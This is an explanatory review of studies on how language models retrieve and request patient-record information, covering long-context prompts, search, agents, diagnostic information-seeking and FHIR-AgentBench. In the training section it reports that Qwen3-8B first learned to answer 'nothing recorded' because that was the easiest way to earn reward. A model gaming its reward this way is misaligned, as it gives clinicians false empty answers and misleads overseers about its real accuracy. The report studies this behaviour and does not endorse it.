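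| Task | Recent notes, up to 8,000 tokens | 60 search passages | Recent notes, up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, with date to within a day | 23.3 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| Names of antibiotics | 62.7 | 77.9 | 73.2 |
| Main diagnoses | 41.8 | 39.8 | 38.5 |

Scans happen throughout a hospital stay, so the last few notes mention only some of them. The search found nearly as many scans as the long prompt did, using about a sixteenth of the text. It helped that the researchers had written a suitable query for each task in advance. For scans, the query was a list of scan types. The diagnosis query, "What are the patient's diagnoses?", was much less specific, and the recent notes did slightly better than the search on that task. All the diagnosis scores were low, which Myers and colleagues think may be partly due to how they scored the task.

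Cahoon and colleagues' test is larger and uses newer models. It has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, based on the notes of 68 Stanford patients who each had at least 100 earlier notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them. The score is the percentage of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

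| Model | Context window | Recent notes, filling the window | Keyword search | Dense search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,000,000 | 79.0 | 69.8 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 272,000 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 75.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 72.5 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 253,953 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 75.8 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | 68.3 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 64.1 |
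| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1,000,000 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 61.7 | not tested |

Eight of the nine models scored higher with dense search than with recent notes, though often by only a point or two. A larger context window did not help much by itself. When Cahoon and colleagues limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 180,000 tokens of recent notes, its score fell by only two points.

The models sometimes missed facts that were in the prompt. One patient came in with a cough and shortness of breath, and a lung function test from 2019 had shown severe obstruction. Claude Opus 4.7 did not mention the test when the prompt was full of notes, but it did with dense search. Cahoon and colleagues blame repeated text and unclear dates. Models can also make less use of information far from the beginning and end of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle".

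At June 2026 prices, filling Claude Opus 4.7's context window cost about $5 per question, a prompt of 180,000 tokens cost 90 cents, and the search excerpts cost 25 cents. A hospital with a thousand questions a day would pay $5,000 a day to fill the window, or $250 to use search excerpts. The agent cost the least, about 13 cents per question, but it took an average of four steps, which had to run one after another.

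The agent's low scores may be due more to its tools than to letting a model search. It could search only by keyword and saw just the first 100 characters of each matching note before deciding whether to open it. With both Claude models, it scored close to ordinary keyword search. It had the most trouble with questions that combined facts from different visits, scoring 20 points lower than on simpler questions. The gap was 12 points with a full window of recent notes. But when an answer depended on notes more than 180,000 tokens back, the score with recent notes fell by 16 points, while the agent and the search systems showed no significant drop.

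In a sample, 99.2% of the facts the models wrote were in the chart, so the main problem was what they left out. The scores make this problem look somewhat worse than it was, because a question can have several good answers. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted other valid answers to a subset of the questions, the average score rose by 12 points.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for many years. Oncologists had already answered the questions from the charts. The agent agreed with them 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the model when it was given as much of the record as fitted in the prompt, and 75.4% for a system that searched repeatedly and rewrote its queries.

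The agent had little advantage over the long prompt on simple lookups, but it was 9.4 points ahead on questions that required applying medical criteria to several documents. Its lead was 13.5 points for the ten patients with the longest records, but that is too few patients to be sure of the size of the effect.

Most of the agent's overall lead came from a library of written instructions for different types of question. Without it, the agent's score fell to 76.6%, less than a percentage point above the long prompt's score. A developer could put the same kind of instructions in a prompt with the full record. The agent's advantage was also smaller with the two strongest of the five models that Moll and colleagues tried, so better models may need less help of this kind.

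Search can be useful even when the history is short. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 100 patient histories, which were simulated conversations based on MIMIC-IV and averaged only 35,000 tokens. The models generally did better with selected passages than with the full history. But a method that did well on ordinary questions did not always get the model to reject a question with a false premise, such as one about a treatment the patient never had.

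### When upfront information is the better choice

A model given information upfront can notice things nobody thought to look for. Suppose a colleague has ordered a CT scan with iodine-based contrast dye for Jane Doe. Doctors usually pause metformin around such a scan when a patient's kidneys work as poorly as hers. If the prompt includes her current orders, the model might point this out. An agent that searches only for her prescription and kidney results will answer the dosing question correctly but won't see the scan order.

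Giving the model the whole record at once is also a good choice for short records. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the records ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Llama-3.1-70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly in the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% in the longest. The accuracy of Llama-Poro-2-70B, whose input limit was too small for the longest records, fell from 92.6% to 6.2%. A hospital should check the length of each record before using this method and have an alternative for records that exceed the model's input limit.

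Outside medicine, too, models sometimes do better with the full text than with search excerpts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) includes a test with facts scattered through long documents. All three models scored slightly higher with the full text, for example 0.56 against 0.52, although the margins of error overlapped.

For routine tasks, a fixed packet is often most practical. If a clinic checks kidney function before every metformin renewal, it needs the same few items each time. The developer can run the rule that selects those items on a thousand old charts and count how often the packet contains the latest creatinine, without using a model. An agent is harder to test because it may choose different queries each time it gets the same question.

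A hospital can also combine the two. The prompt could contain the patient's allergies, current medications, diagnoses, open orders and latest test results, and the model could have tools for anything older or more detailed. For Jane Doe, the prompt would include the creatinine result and the CT order, and the model could still look up how her kidney function had changed over the past ten years. The packet should state its limits, for example "test results since 16 March 2025", so that the model can tell when to look up older results.

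## Do models ask for the information they need?

Giving a model part of the record and tools to retrieve the rest works only if the model identifies what is missing and requests it. Researchers have mostly studied this through diagnosis tasks, in which the model starts with a short description of a patient, requests more information in steps, and decides when it has enough to name the disease. Most models do worse this way than when they receive everything upfront, although a recent test found the opposite for some models.

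### Fetching and eliciting

Suppose Jane Doe's doctor wants to know why Jane's kidney function has worsened. Some of the relevant facts are already in her chart, but someone has to get the others by asking her or taking a blood sample.

| What the doctor wants to know | Where the answer is | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Her eGFR last June | In the record | Search for it |
| Which drugs her doctors have prescribed | In the record | Search for them |
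| Whether she has been vomiting or taking ibuprofen | Only she knows | Ask her |
| Her creatinine today | Nobody has measured it | Order a blood test |

Papers often use "information seeking" for both fetching, which is searching the record, and eliciting, which is asking the patient or ordering a test. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might ask the patient about ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, but then search the record for creatinine under the wrong code.

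The consequences of asking for too much also differ. An unnecessary search wastes a little time and exposes some private data, while an unnecessary test costs money and can hurt the patient. Software can list everything in a chart, but there is no complete list of the questions a doctor could ask.

Simulations often combine eliciting new information with retrieving existing records. When the model "orders" a blood test, the software returns a result that a real patient's doctors obtained years ago. The model has to decide for itself which test to order, but it can only get results for tests those doctors chose to run.

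### Diagnosis with some or all of the results

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap most directly. Its benchmark, MedR-Bench, includes 957 diagnostic cases from published case reports. To test how well a model asks for the information it needs, the benchmark gives it the patient's history and physical examination. The model then requests test results from GPT-4o, which plays the patient and has the results from the case report.

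Qiu and colleagues compared three conditions: one round of requests, as many rounds as the model wanted (up to five), and all the results upfront. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Model | One round | Up to five rounds | All results | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.6 | 68.8 | 86.8 | 18.1 |
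| OpenAI o3-mini | 65.0 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen-QwQ | 63.7 | 74.7 | 85.1 | 10.4 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 | 23.2 |

Extra rounds of requests did not help the models find more of the tests in the case reports. DeepSeek-R1 requested 43.6% of them in one round and 40.7% when it had up to five. The models often repeated requests for results they already had, or for results the simulated patient had said were unavailable. Qwen-QwQ's accuracy rose by 11 points with the extra rounds, although it found hardly any more of the tests. Qiu and colleagues think the extra rounds helped by giving models more chances to analyse the results they had.

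The models got most diagnoses right with only about 40% of the tests, so many of the missing tests can't have been essential. MIRA, an agent described in a later section, requested about half of the recorded blood tests yet diagnosed better than the physicians. The share of tests a model requests is therefore a poor measure of its diagnostic ability.

The gap probably overstates how much poor requests hurt performance. A case report includes the tests that a doctor thought worth doing and publishing, and this selection is a clue. If a report gives the amount of copper in the patient's urine, for example, the doctor probably suspected Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. A model that is given all the results gets this hint, whereas one that has to request them may ask for a sensible alternative test and get nothing because the report doesn't mention it.

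Missing results also made the models' explanations less reliable. An automated checker judged 94.9% of o3-mini's reasoning steps factually correct when it had all the results, but only 83.2% after one round of requests.

### Earlier and newer tests

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar gap with older models. It used the MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 patients whose abdominal pain had one of four causes, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. The test combined eliciting with fetching, because the model chose which examinations, blood tests and scans to request, and the software returned what was in the record.

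| Model | Correct with all information | Correct when requesting it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Some of the errors occurred because the models did not request the tests they needed. OASST requested a pancreatic enzyme test, a standard blood test for pancreatitis, in only 56.5% of the pancreatitis cases, and it diagnosed 44.1% of those cases correctly. But the models also had trouble with data they did receive. Llama 2 Chat recognized only half of the high laboratory results as high, even when the normal range was provided. Its accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 percentage points when it received only the laboratory results instead of all the patient information.

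*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into simulated consultations, which test whether a model can elicit the information it needs. Accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its level on the original questions. Researchers still use the benchmark. In the version that *Medmarks* (2026) describes, the model talks to a simulated patient and a second program that supplies test results, for up to 20 turns by default.

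A year after Hager and colleagues' study, the models in MedR-Bench all did best with full information, so extra data no longer seemed to confuse them in the same way. Newer results on requesting information are mixed. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of clinical tests, reported that existing studies all found lower performance with incomplete information. GPT-5.4 was a clear exception in *KlinikeBench* (2026), which compares a simulated consultation, where the model has to ask for information, with a single prompt containing the full intake information. Over 333 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in the consultation, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 64.2% to 18.0%. The two formats also present the information differently, so asking good questions may not explain the whole difference.

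A high score with full information is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do when it has to ask, so a hospital that wants a model to use tools should test it with tools. In *ClinVerse* (2026), which also tests whether models can elicit information, the ranking of models changed substantially between the two settings. Even with full information, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right category of disease in only 54% of cases and the right subtype in 45%. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports a similar change in psychiatry, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with full information but lost the most accuracy when the information arrived in stages.

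### Which missing information costs most

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) removed one type of information at a time from 469 diagnostic cases and measured the effect on Llama 3.3 70B. This part of the study measures how much each type of information helped the model. It does not measure fetching or eliciting, because the model could not ask for anything.

| Information removed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
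|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 19.8 |
| Imaging results | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Physical examination | 7.1 |

Blood test and scan results, the two most valuable types of information, are usually in the record once the tests are done, so a model with good tools can fetch them. Because these results are so valuable, a search that misses laboratory results because they are recorded under a local code can do a lot of harm.

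The ranking comes from testing one model on exam questions and published picture quizzes, where a single laboratory value is often enough to identify the answer. It will not hold for every clinical question. For example, if a doctor wants to know whether a new drug is making Jane Doe dizzy, her own account matters more than her potassium level.

### Do models that request more do better?

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 invented but realistic cases of blood cancer and related diseases. Each case in their benchmark, OncoRounds, follows the patient through three rounds, from a clinic visit to the hospital ward and then to a final, detailed diagnosis. The model can request one item per turn. The benchmark mostly tests whether models elicit information rather than fetch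 it from the record, but the detailed history of earlier treatment, which a deployed model could fetch, is also unavailable until the third round.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 68.1%, which is the average of its scores for the diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses and the treatment plan. It scored 84.2% on diagnosis alone. The next table gives the averages for all the models.

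| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data requested | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnosis fully correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

In the third round, many models requested one or two items and then answered without looking at the genetic tests that determine treatment. Models that requested a larger share of the data also tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by failing to seek information, not by a lack of medical knowledge.

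The study can't show how many of the errors would have disappeared if the models had requested everything, because no group of models received all the data upfront. Stronger models may also request more and reason better, so requests and scores could correlate even if the extra requests made no difference. The number of requests alone doesn't determine the score. GLM 4.7 averaged 5.6 requests per round and scored 50.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 and scored 64.8%.

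The fall in fully correct diagnoses is also partly due to stricter marking, as Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disease, was enough for full marks in the first round. By the third, the model had to identify a relapsed or treatment-resistant leukemia with its subtype, chromosome changes and risk group. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 lost full marks. Some may have failed because they never requested the chromosome test, and others because they had the result but left it out of the diagnosis, but the overall scores do not separate the two.

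Early errors often persisted. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the third round. Of the 307 that were right, 49% stayed right. The first rate is about a third higher than the second, although Braitsch and colleagues describe it as nearly twice as high. The stricter marking affects both rates. Models varied widely in how many of their initial errors they corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

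Braitsch and colleagues scored the models' written reasoning on a rubric for judging doctors' notes, and 91% of it rated as high quality, although the models' overall scores averaged only 56.3%. A clinician who reads a well-argued answer may not realize that the model never requested the deciding test. Showing the clinician which items the model requested and which it didn't would be more useful.

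### Why models stop too early

One explanation is that models stop as soon as an answer seems plausible. Doctors make the same mistake, known as premature closure. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied it separately from the choice of questions by giving models facts from 1,050 published cases one at a time, in a fixed order. After each fact, the model could wait for the next one or give a final answer from ten possible diagnoses. The model can't choose what it gets, so this is neither fetching nor eliciting.

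For each case, Feng and colleagues marked the earliest point at which the facts ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses. They dropped a case from the test unless three other language models agreed on this point. An answer given before this point is premature even if it is right.

Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 24.6%. When they turned on DeepSeek's reasoning mode, it answered too early in 97.3% of cases and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The other six models they tested in this mode also answered too early more often than they did without it.

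Feng and colleagues then blocked models from answering until they had enough evidence. Among cases that a model had originally answered too early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, depending on the model. This is good evidence that stopping early causes errors, but a hospital could not use the same method because nobody knows in advance when the evidence for a new patient will be sufficient. Some of the larger and newer models waited too long, either continuing to wait after they had enough evidence or never answering.

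*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a simpler version of the same experiment. Models that saw the diagnostic question first often answered before receiving all the facts, and some answered before receiving any. When the question came last, accuracy was on average 20.1% higher and close to the accuracy when everything was given in a single prompt. The facts were the same in both cases, so the models could use them when they couldn't answer early.

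Another explanation is anchoring, which means holding on to a first impression despite later evidence. The persistent errors in OncoRounds fit this, but there is little direct evidence. Braitsch and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for reasoning errors such as anchoring and premature closure, and it found errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the answers it checked. Feng and colleagues found that changing the order of the early facts changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. Some of this effect may be general instability, because the models' next response also often changed when the researchers inserted a repeated fact or an irrelevant sentence.

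Training may be the underlying problem. Exam questions and published cases usually include all the relevant facts, so a model trained on them rarely sees a doctor decide what to ask. Braitsch and colleagues suggest this, as does *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which adds that hospitals seldom record real consultations. In Sun and Liu's test of how well models elicit information, two models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. On patients from a Chinese hospital, for example, OpenBioLLM's first choice of diagnosis was right 29% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen 2.5. The models also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

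Better questions would not always lead to a correct diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026) tests how well models gather information about patients who may have two diseases at once. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a simple decision tree but got less information from each. It still did worse than the tree when given the tree's evidence or even the full record, although a separate classifier could identify both diseases in most patients from the same record.

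### What helps

Telling models to ask more questions doesn't seem to be enough. According to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), instructing models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse in MediQ, an earlier benchmark. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, telling models they could hold off on a diagnosis helped only a little.

Letting models take more steps or ask more questions has a modest effect. In *KlinikeBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 28% of tasks with the default limit of 32 steps and 36% with no limit. Claude Opus 5 passed 34% with the default limit, 40% with a limit of 60 and 38% with no limit. When Sun and colleagues raised the limit on questions from 10 to 20, none of the models they tested improved significantly.

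Choosing better questions is more promising. Wong and colleagues built MedClarify, in which the model lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each, writes several candidate questions, and asks the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. MedClarify measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Four equally likely diagnoses, two involving the heart and two the lungs, give 2 bits of uncertainty. A question that reliably separates heart from lungs leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. A question that can only confirm or exclude one of the four has a one in four chance of identifying the diagnosis and otherwise leaves three possibilities, so it gains about 0.8 bits on average. MedClarify also treats similar diseases as partly the same, which favors questions that rule out a whole group.

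In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. With ordinary questioning, the model asked ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

When the model started with almost no information, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than answering immediately. But it was only 5.7 points more accurate than ordinary questioning, so most of the gain came from asking any questions. The advantage was also smaller with a newer model, GPT-5.1, whose accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.4% on one set of cases. The simulated patients gave clear answers, which real patients often don't.

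Sun and colleagues trained a small separate model to choose the questions and another to make a first diagnosis, using simulated patients based on real hospital records. On the Chinese patients, the system's first choice after ten questions was correct 49% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen 2.5 alone. The team estimates that better questions accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement, and the trained diagnosis model for the rest. After a second round of questions to compare the most likely diseases, the system was right in 42% of these cases, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 39% when it read the complete records.

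The largest gains came from checking the evidence before accepting an answer. In Feng and colleagues' system, the model proposes a diagnosis and cites the facts that support it. A separate step checks those facts against a reference on how to tell similar diseases apart, and the software accepts the diagnosis only if the facts are sufficient. This raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models. The models chose from only ten possible answers in each case, so the gains might be smaller in practice, where there is no such list.

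This kind of check should be easier to build for fetching, because a developer can often specify in advance what data a question requires. For Jane Doe's metformin renewal, the software could hold back the answer until the model has fetched her current dose and her latest creatinine, or has searched every code the hospital uses for creatinine and found nothing. It could also make the model check for newer results before relying on an old one, such as last June's eGFR.

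## How accurately do models answer questions from FHIR data?

Researchers test how well a model retrieves data by asking it questions that the record already answers, such as when a patient last had a phosphate test. Tests of diagnosis reveal little about retrieval alone because they also require other skills. Several groups measure retrieval with FHIR-AgentBench. The best agent in the original 2025 study answered half the questions correctly, and a small model trained on the benchmark later reached 77%. Newer models can score above 95% on a narrower set of questions, but only when researchers tell them how to interpret the record.

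### How the benchmark works

Lee and colleagues took their questions from an earlier benchmark, whose developers collected them from more than 200 healthcare professionals. They kept questions about a single patient and dropped those that could not be answered from the FHIR data, leaving 2,931. The records are those of the 100 patients in the public MIMIC-IV demo. Its dates are shifted into the future to protect privacy, so a question may include a note such as "Assume the current time is 2133-12-31."

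The earlier benchmark came with a database query for each question. Lee and colleagues ran these queries on the original MIMIC-IV tables to get the correct answers. They then changed the queries to return every row used to produce an answer and matched the rows to FHIR resources, so the benchmark lists the resources each question requires. Four-fifths of the questions require two resources or fewer. The others require about 70 on average, and one requires 2,257.

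For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer is zero, "no" or an empty list because the record contains no match. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept these questions because many benchmarks assume that a match always exists.

They measured retrieval in two ways:

```
recall    = needed resources fetched / all needed resources
precision = needed resources fetched / all resources fetched
```

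If a question requires 68 of a patient's 5,000 Observations and the agent fetches all 5,000, its recall is 100% and its precision is 1.4%. The third measure, answer correctness, is the share of questions the agent gets right. A language model, o4-mini, marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 97% of a sample of 500.

### Results by design

The table shows how o4-mini did with each arrangement of tools. With one turn, the agent had a single chance to retrieve data before answering.

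| Tools | Turns | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own FHIR queries | One | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| Fixed retrieval | One | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| Fixed retrieval and code | One | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Fixed retrieval | Several | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Fixed retrieval and code | Several | 35% | 68% | 50% |

The agent with the highest recall gave the fewest correct answers. It often retrieved the right data but could not pick out the answer without code. The model mattered less than the tools. With the best design, the other three models Lee and colleagues tested scored between 44% and 47%.

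The agent that wrote its own queries had the lowest recall, but it cannot be compared fairly with the best design because Lee and colleagues did not give it code or extra turns. It did slightly better than the agent with fixed retrieval, which also had one turn and no code.

The overall scores also hide large differences between types of question. These are the results for o4-mini with several turns:

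| What the question requires | Correct without code | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 97% | 100% |
| Procedures | 92% | 81% |
| Visits | 89% | 79% |
| Test results and measurements | 1% | 37% |
| Prescriptions and drugs | 5% | 14% |
| Nothing (the correct answer is empty) | 9% | 74% |

A model can read through a patient's few visits and diagnoses directly, but the patient may also have thousands of measurements. Lee and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens, while the average record has about 3 million, and their early attempts to put whole records in the prompt consistently failed. Even when the agent used code, which keeps the data outside the prompt, it did worst on prescriptions and test results, the two kinds of data needed to answer Jane Doe's metformin question.

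About half of the improvement from adding code came from questions whose correct answer was "none". An agent can get these right by searching badly and finding nothing. The agent that wrote its own queries answered 41% of them correctly, compared with 2% of the questions about measurements. Questions with the answer "none" made up roughly two-fifths of all its correct answers.

### Do irrelevant resources make answers worse?

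Lee and colleagues examined whether the irrelevant data returned by broad retrieval tools affects accuracy. They took only the questions for which an agent had fetched all the necessary data, and compared accuracy at different levels of precision, the share of fetched data that was relevant. Agents answered correctly more often when precision was higher, but they made many mistakes even at the highest level.

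This fits the evidence that models overlook facts in long prompts, but the type of question may explain part of the effect. When the best agent answered questions about diagnoses, 84% of the resources it fetched were relevant, and it got every answer right. For questions about measurements, 2% of the resources were relevant, and it answered 37% correctly. Listing diagnoses is probably easier than counting measurements over several months, regardless of how much irrelevant data the agent fetches.

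### Where the agents went wrong

Lee and colleagues published the steps behind several wrong answers. The first three below are familiar from the comparison of tool designs.

| Question | Agent's answer | Correct answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ostomy outputs since a given date? | 0 | 68 | Searched procedures instead of measurements |
| When was the respiratory rate first below 23 today? | No result | 2 a.m. | Searched for a standard code where the data had a local one |
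| How many famotidine prescriptions in the last hospital visit? | 0 | 1 | Did not follow the reference to the drug |
| How many hospital visits in the past year? | 2 | 1 | Counted an outpatient visit |
| How many hemoglobin tests since July 2184? | 3 | 2 | Matched the test's name instead of its code |

The first two errors occurred during retrieval. In the famotidine case, the agent retrieved the right prescriptions but misread them. All three searches ran without an error message, and a clinician would have had no obvious reason to doubt the answers.

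The hemoglobin case is less clear-cut. The agent counted a result that had "Hemoglobin" in its name but not the local code 51222, the only code the benchmark accepts. Three might be a reasonable answer for a doctor who wanted to know how often the patient's hemoglobin had been measured. A hospital that writes its own test questions has to decide in advance which codes count.

### Knowing FHIR is not enough

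Models do well when asked about the standard directly, so these mistakes may not come from poor knowledge of it. In *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models two sets of 150 multiple-choice questions, one on general FHIR concepts and one on FHIR's web interface. GPT-4o scored 94% and 93%. It also identified resource types almost perfectly when the researchers removed the labels.

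Small models did well too. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 95% of the general questions correctly. Six people who worked with FHIR data scored 76% to 94%, although each answered only a third of the questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which may have made them easier for language models.

The models did much worse when they had to write FHIR themselves. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 36% at turning a clinical note into the matching FHIR resources. Every field was compared with the original data. GPT-4o had written the notes from that data, so a model would also lose marks for any detail GPT-4o had left out.

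A model can therefore have learned what an Observation is without having learned that one hospital records respiratory rate under code 220210. It has to get that code from the hospital's data or from someone who knows it.

### Training a small model on the benchmark

Many hospitals want to run models on their own computers so that patient data never leaves the hospital. The models they can afford to run there are usually small, and small models do poorly on FHIR-AgentBench without extra training. Knorr and colleagues tried to improve the performance of one small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. They tested it on 424 questions.

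| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% |
| o4-mini | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% |
| GLM-5 (744 billion parameters) | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 77% |

Training did not require examples of which tool calls to make. The model attempted each training question eight times, and each attempt earned 1 point if the final answer was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a physician's on 96% of the answers they both checked.

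The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the other seven:

```
advantage = (score - average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about -0.6. Training makes the text of correct attempts, including tool calls, more likely and the text of wrong attempts less likely. It also limits how much the model can change in one step. All the text in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the method cannot single out the tool call that caused a mistake.

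When all eight attempts at a question get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Knorr and colleagues' first two training runs included such sets of attempts and reached 64% and 62%. A third run, which discarded them, reached 77%.

The untrained model found the right answer at least once in five tries for 47% of the questions. The trained model averaged 77%, so it had probably learned new skills instead of just using its old ones more reliably. With five tries, it found the right answer at least once for 80% of the questions, hardly more than its average. Asking it the same question again would therefore rarely correct a mistake, and getting the same answer several times is little reassurance.

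During training, Qwen3-8B first learned to answer that nothing was recorded. This was the easiest way to earn points, because 110 of the 424 test questions had an empty answer. Giving that answer every time would score 26%, more than the model scored before training. It later learned to answer the other kinds of question, but became somewhat less accurate on those with empty answers.

The reward was the same for every wrong answer. In a hospital, wrongly reporting that a patient has no recorded allergy could be much worse than miscounting visits. A developer could subtract points for a false "nothing found", although that might make the model more likely to invent a result.

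### Would the training work at another hospital?

Knorr and colleagues say their model learned the conventions of the server it was trained on. This is useful at a hospital with the same conventions, but a model that learned where one hospital keeps its respiratory rates may look in the wrong place at another. Knorr and colleagues did not test the model on a second hospital's data.

The training and test questions probably also involve the same patients. The server held the benchmark's 100 patients, and the study does not describe separate training and test groups for them. The benchmark has about 29 questions per patient, so a random split of the questions would put nearly every patient in both sets. The researchers also compared the three training runs on the 424 test questions, so the best run's score may be slightly too high.

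*FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether such training carries over. In its system, the model writes a query in FHIRPath, HL7's language for selecting values from FHIR data, and software runs the query on the patient's record, so the model never reads the record itself. With o4-mini, this took about 1,600 tokens per question, compared with 630,000 when the model read the retrieved resources. Without training, no model answered more than 42% of questions correctly with either method.

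Frew and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini and two other small OpenAI models on example questions and queries, and tested them in three ways:

| Test questions | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Familiar questions in new words | GPT-4o mini rose from 27% to 79% |
| New kinds of question about familiar resource types | All three models improved |
| Questions that required resource types absent from the training | Accuracy fell |

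The fall on the third test suggests that the models overfitted to the types of data in their training set. The test used the same 100 patients and the same server, so it does not show how the models would handle another hospital's codes, but the result is not encouraging. Accuracy did rise as the number of patients in the training data increased from 10 to 30 to 100, so training on data from several hospitals might help.

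Some of the trained models' remaining errors were unrelated to FHIR. In up to 30% of one model's errors, the query was right except for the date. For example, when asked for the last intravenous prescription "until last year", the model included the current year.

A hospital could train a model on its own server, where learning local conventions would help. It would first need a large set of questions with checked answers, and it might have to retrain the model after changing its codes or record system.

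Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, propose storing lessons as written rules instead of in the model's parameters. A model practises on a simulated record system while another model judges each step and turns it into a general rule, such as how to calculate an age from a date of birth. The software later looks up the most relevant rule and adds it to the prompt. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 23 percentage points on MedAgentBench, a test of clinical tasks in a simulated record system. Staff can read and correct the rules, which they could hardly do with parameters. Yang and colleagues suggest that each hospital could generate its own rules, but have not yet tested this at several sites.

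### Small models and unreliable servers

FHIR-AgentBench assumes that the server works properly. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions with five kinds of server fault. The server might reject the usual name for a search filter, fail temporarily, return only part of the patient's history, mix in another patient's data, or supply a preliminary result that conflicted with the final one.

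Each model answered every question once with each fault, for a total of 500 attempts. The table shows the two models that did best.

| Help given to the model | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% |
| A written checklist for handling faults | 22% | 35% |
| MedGuard, software that checks each reply | 26% | 37% |

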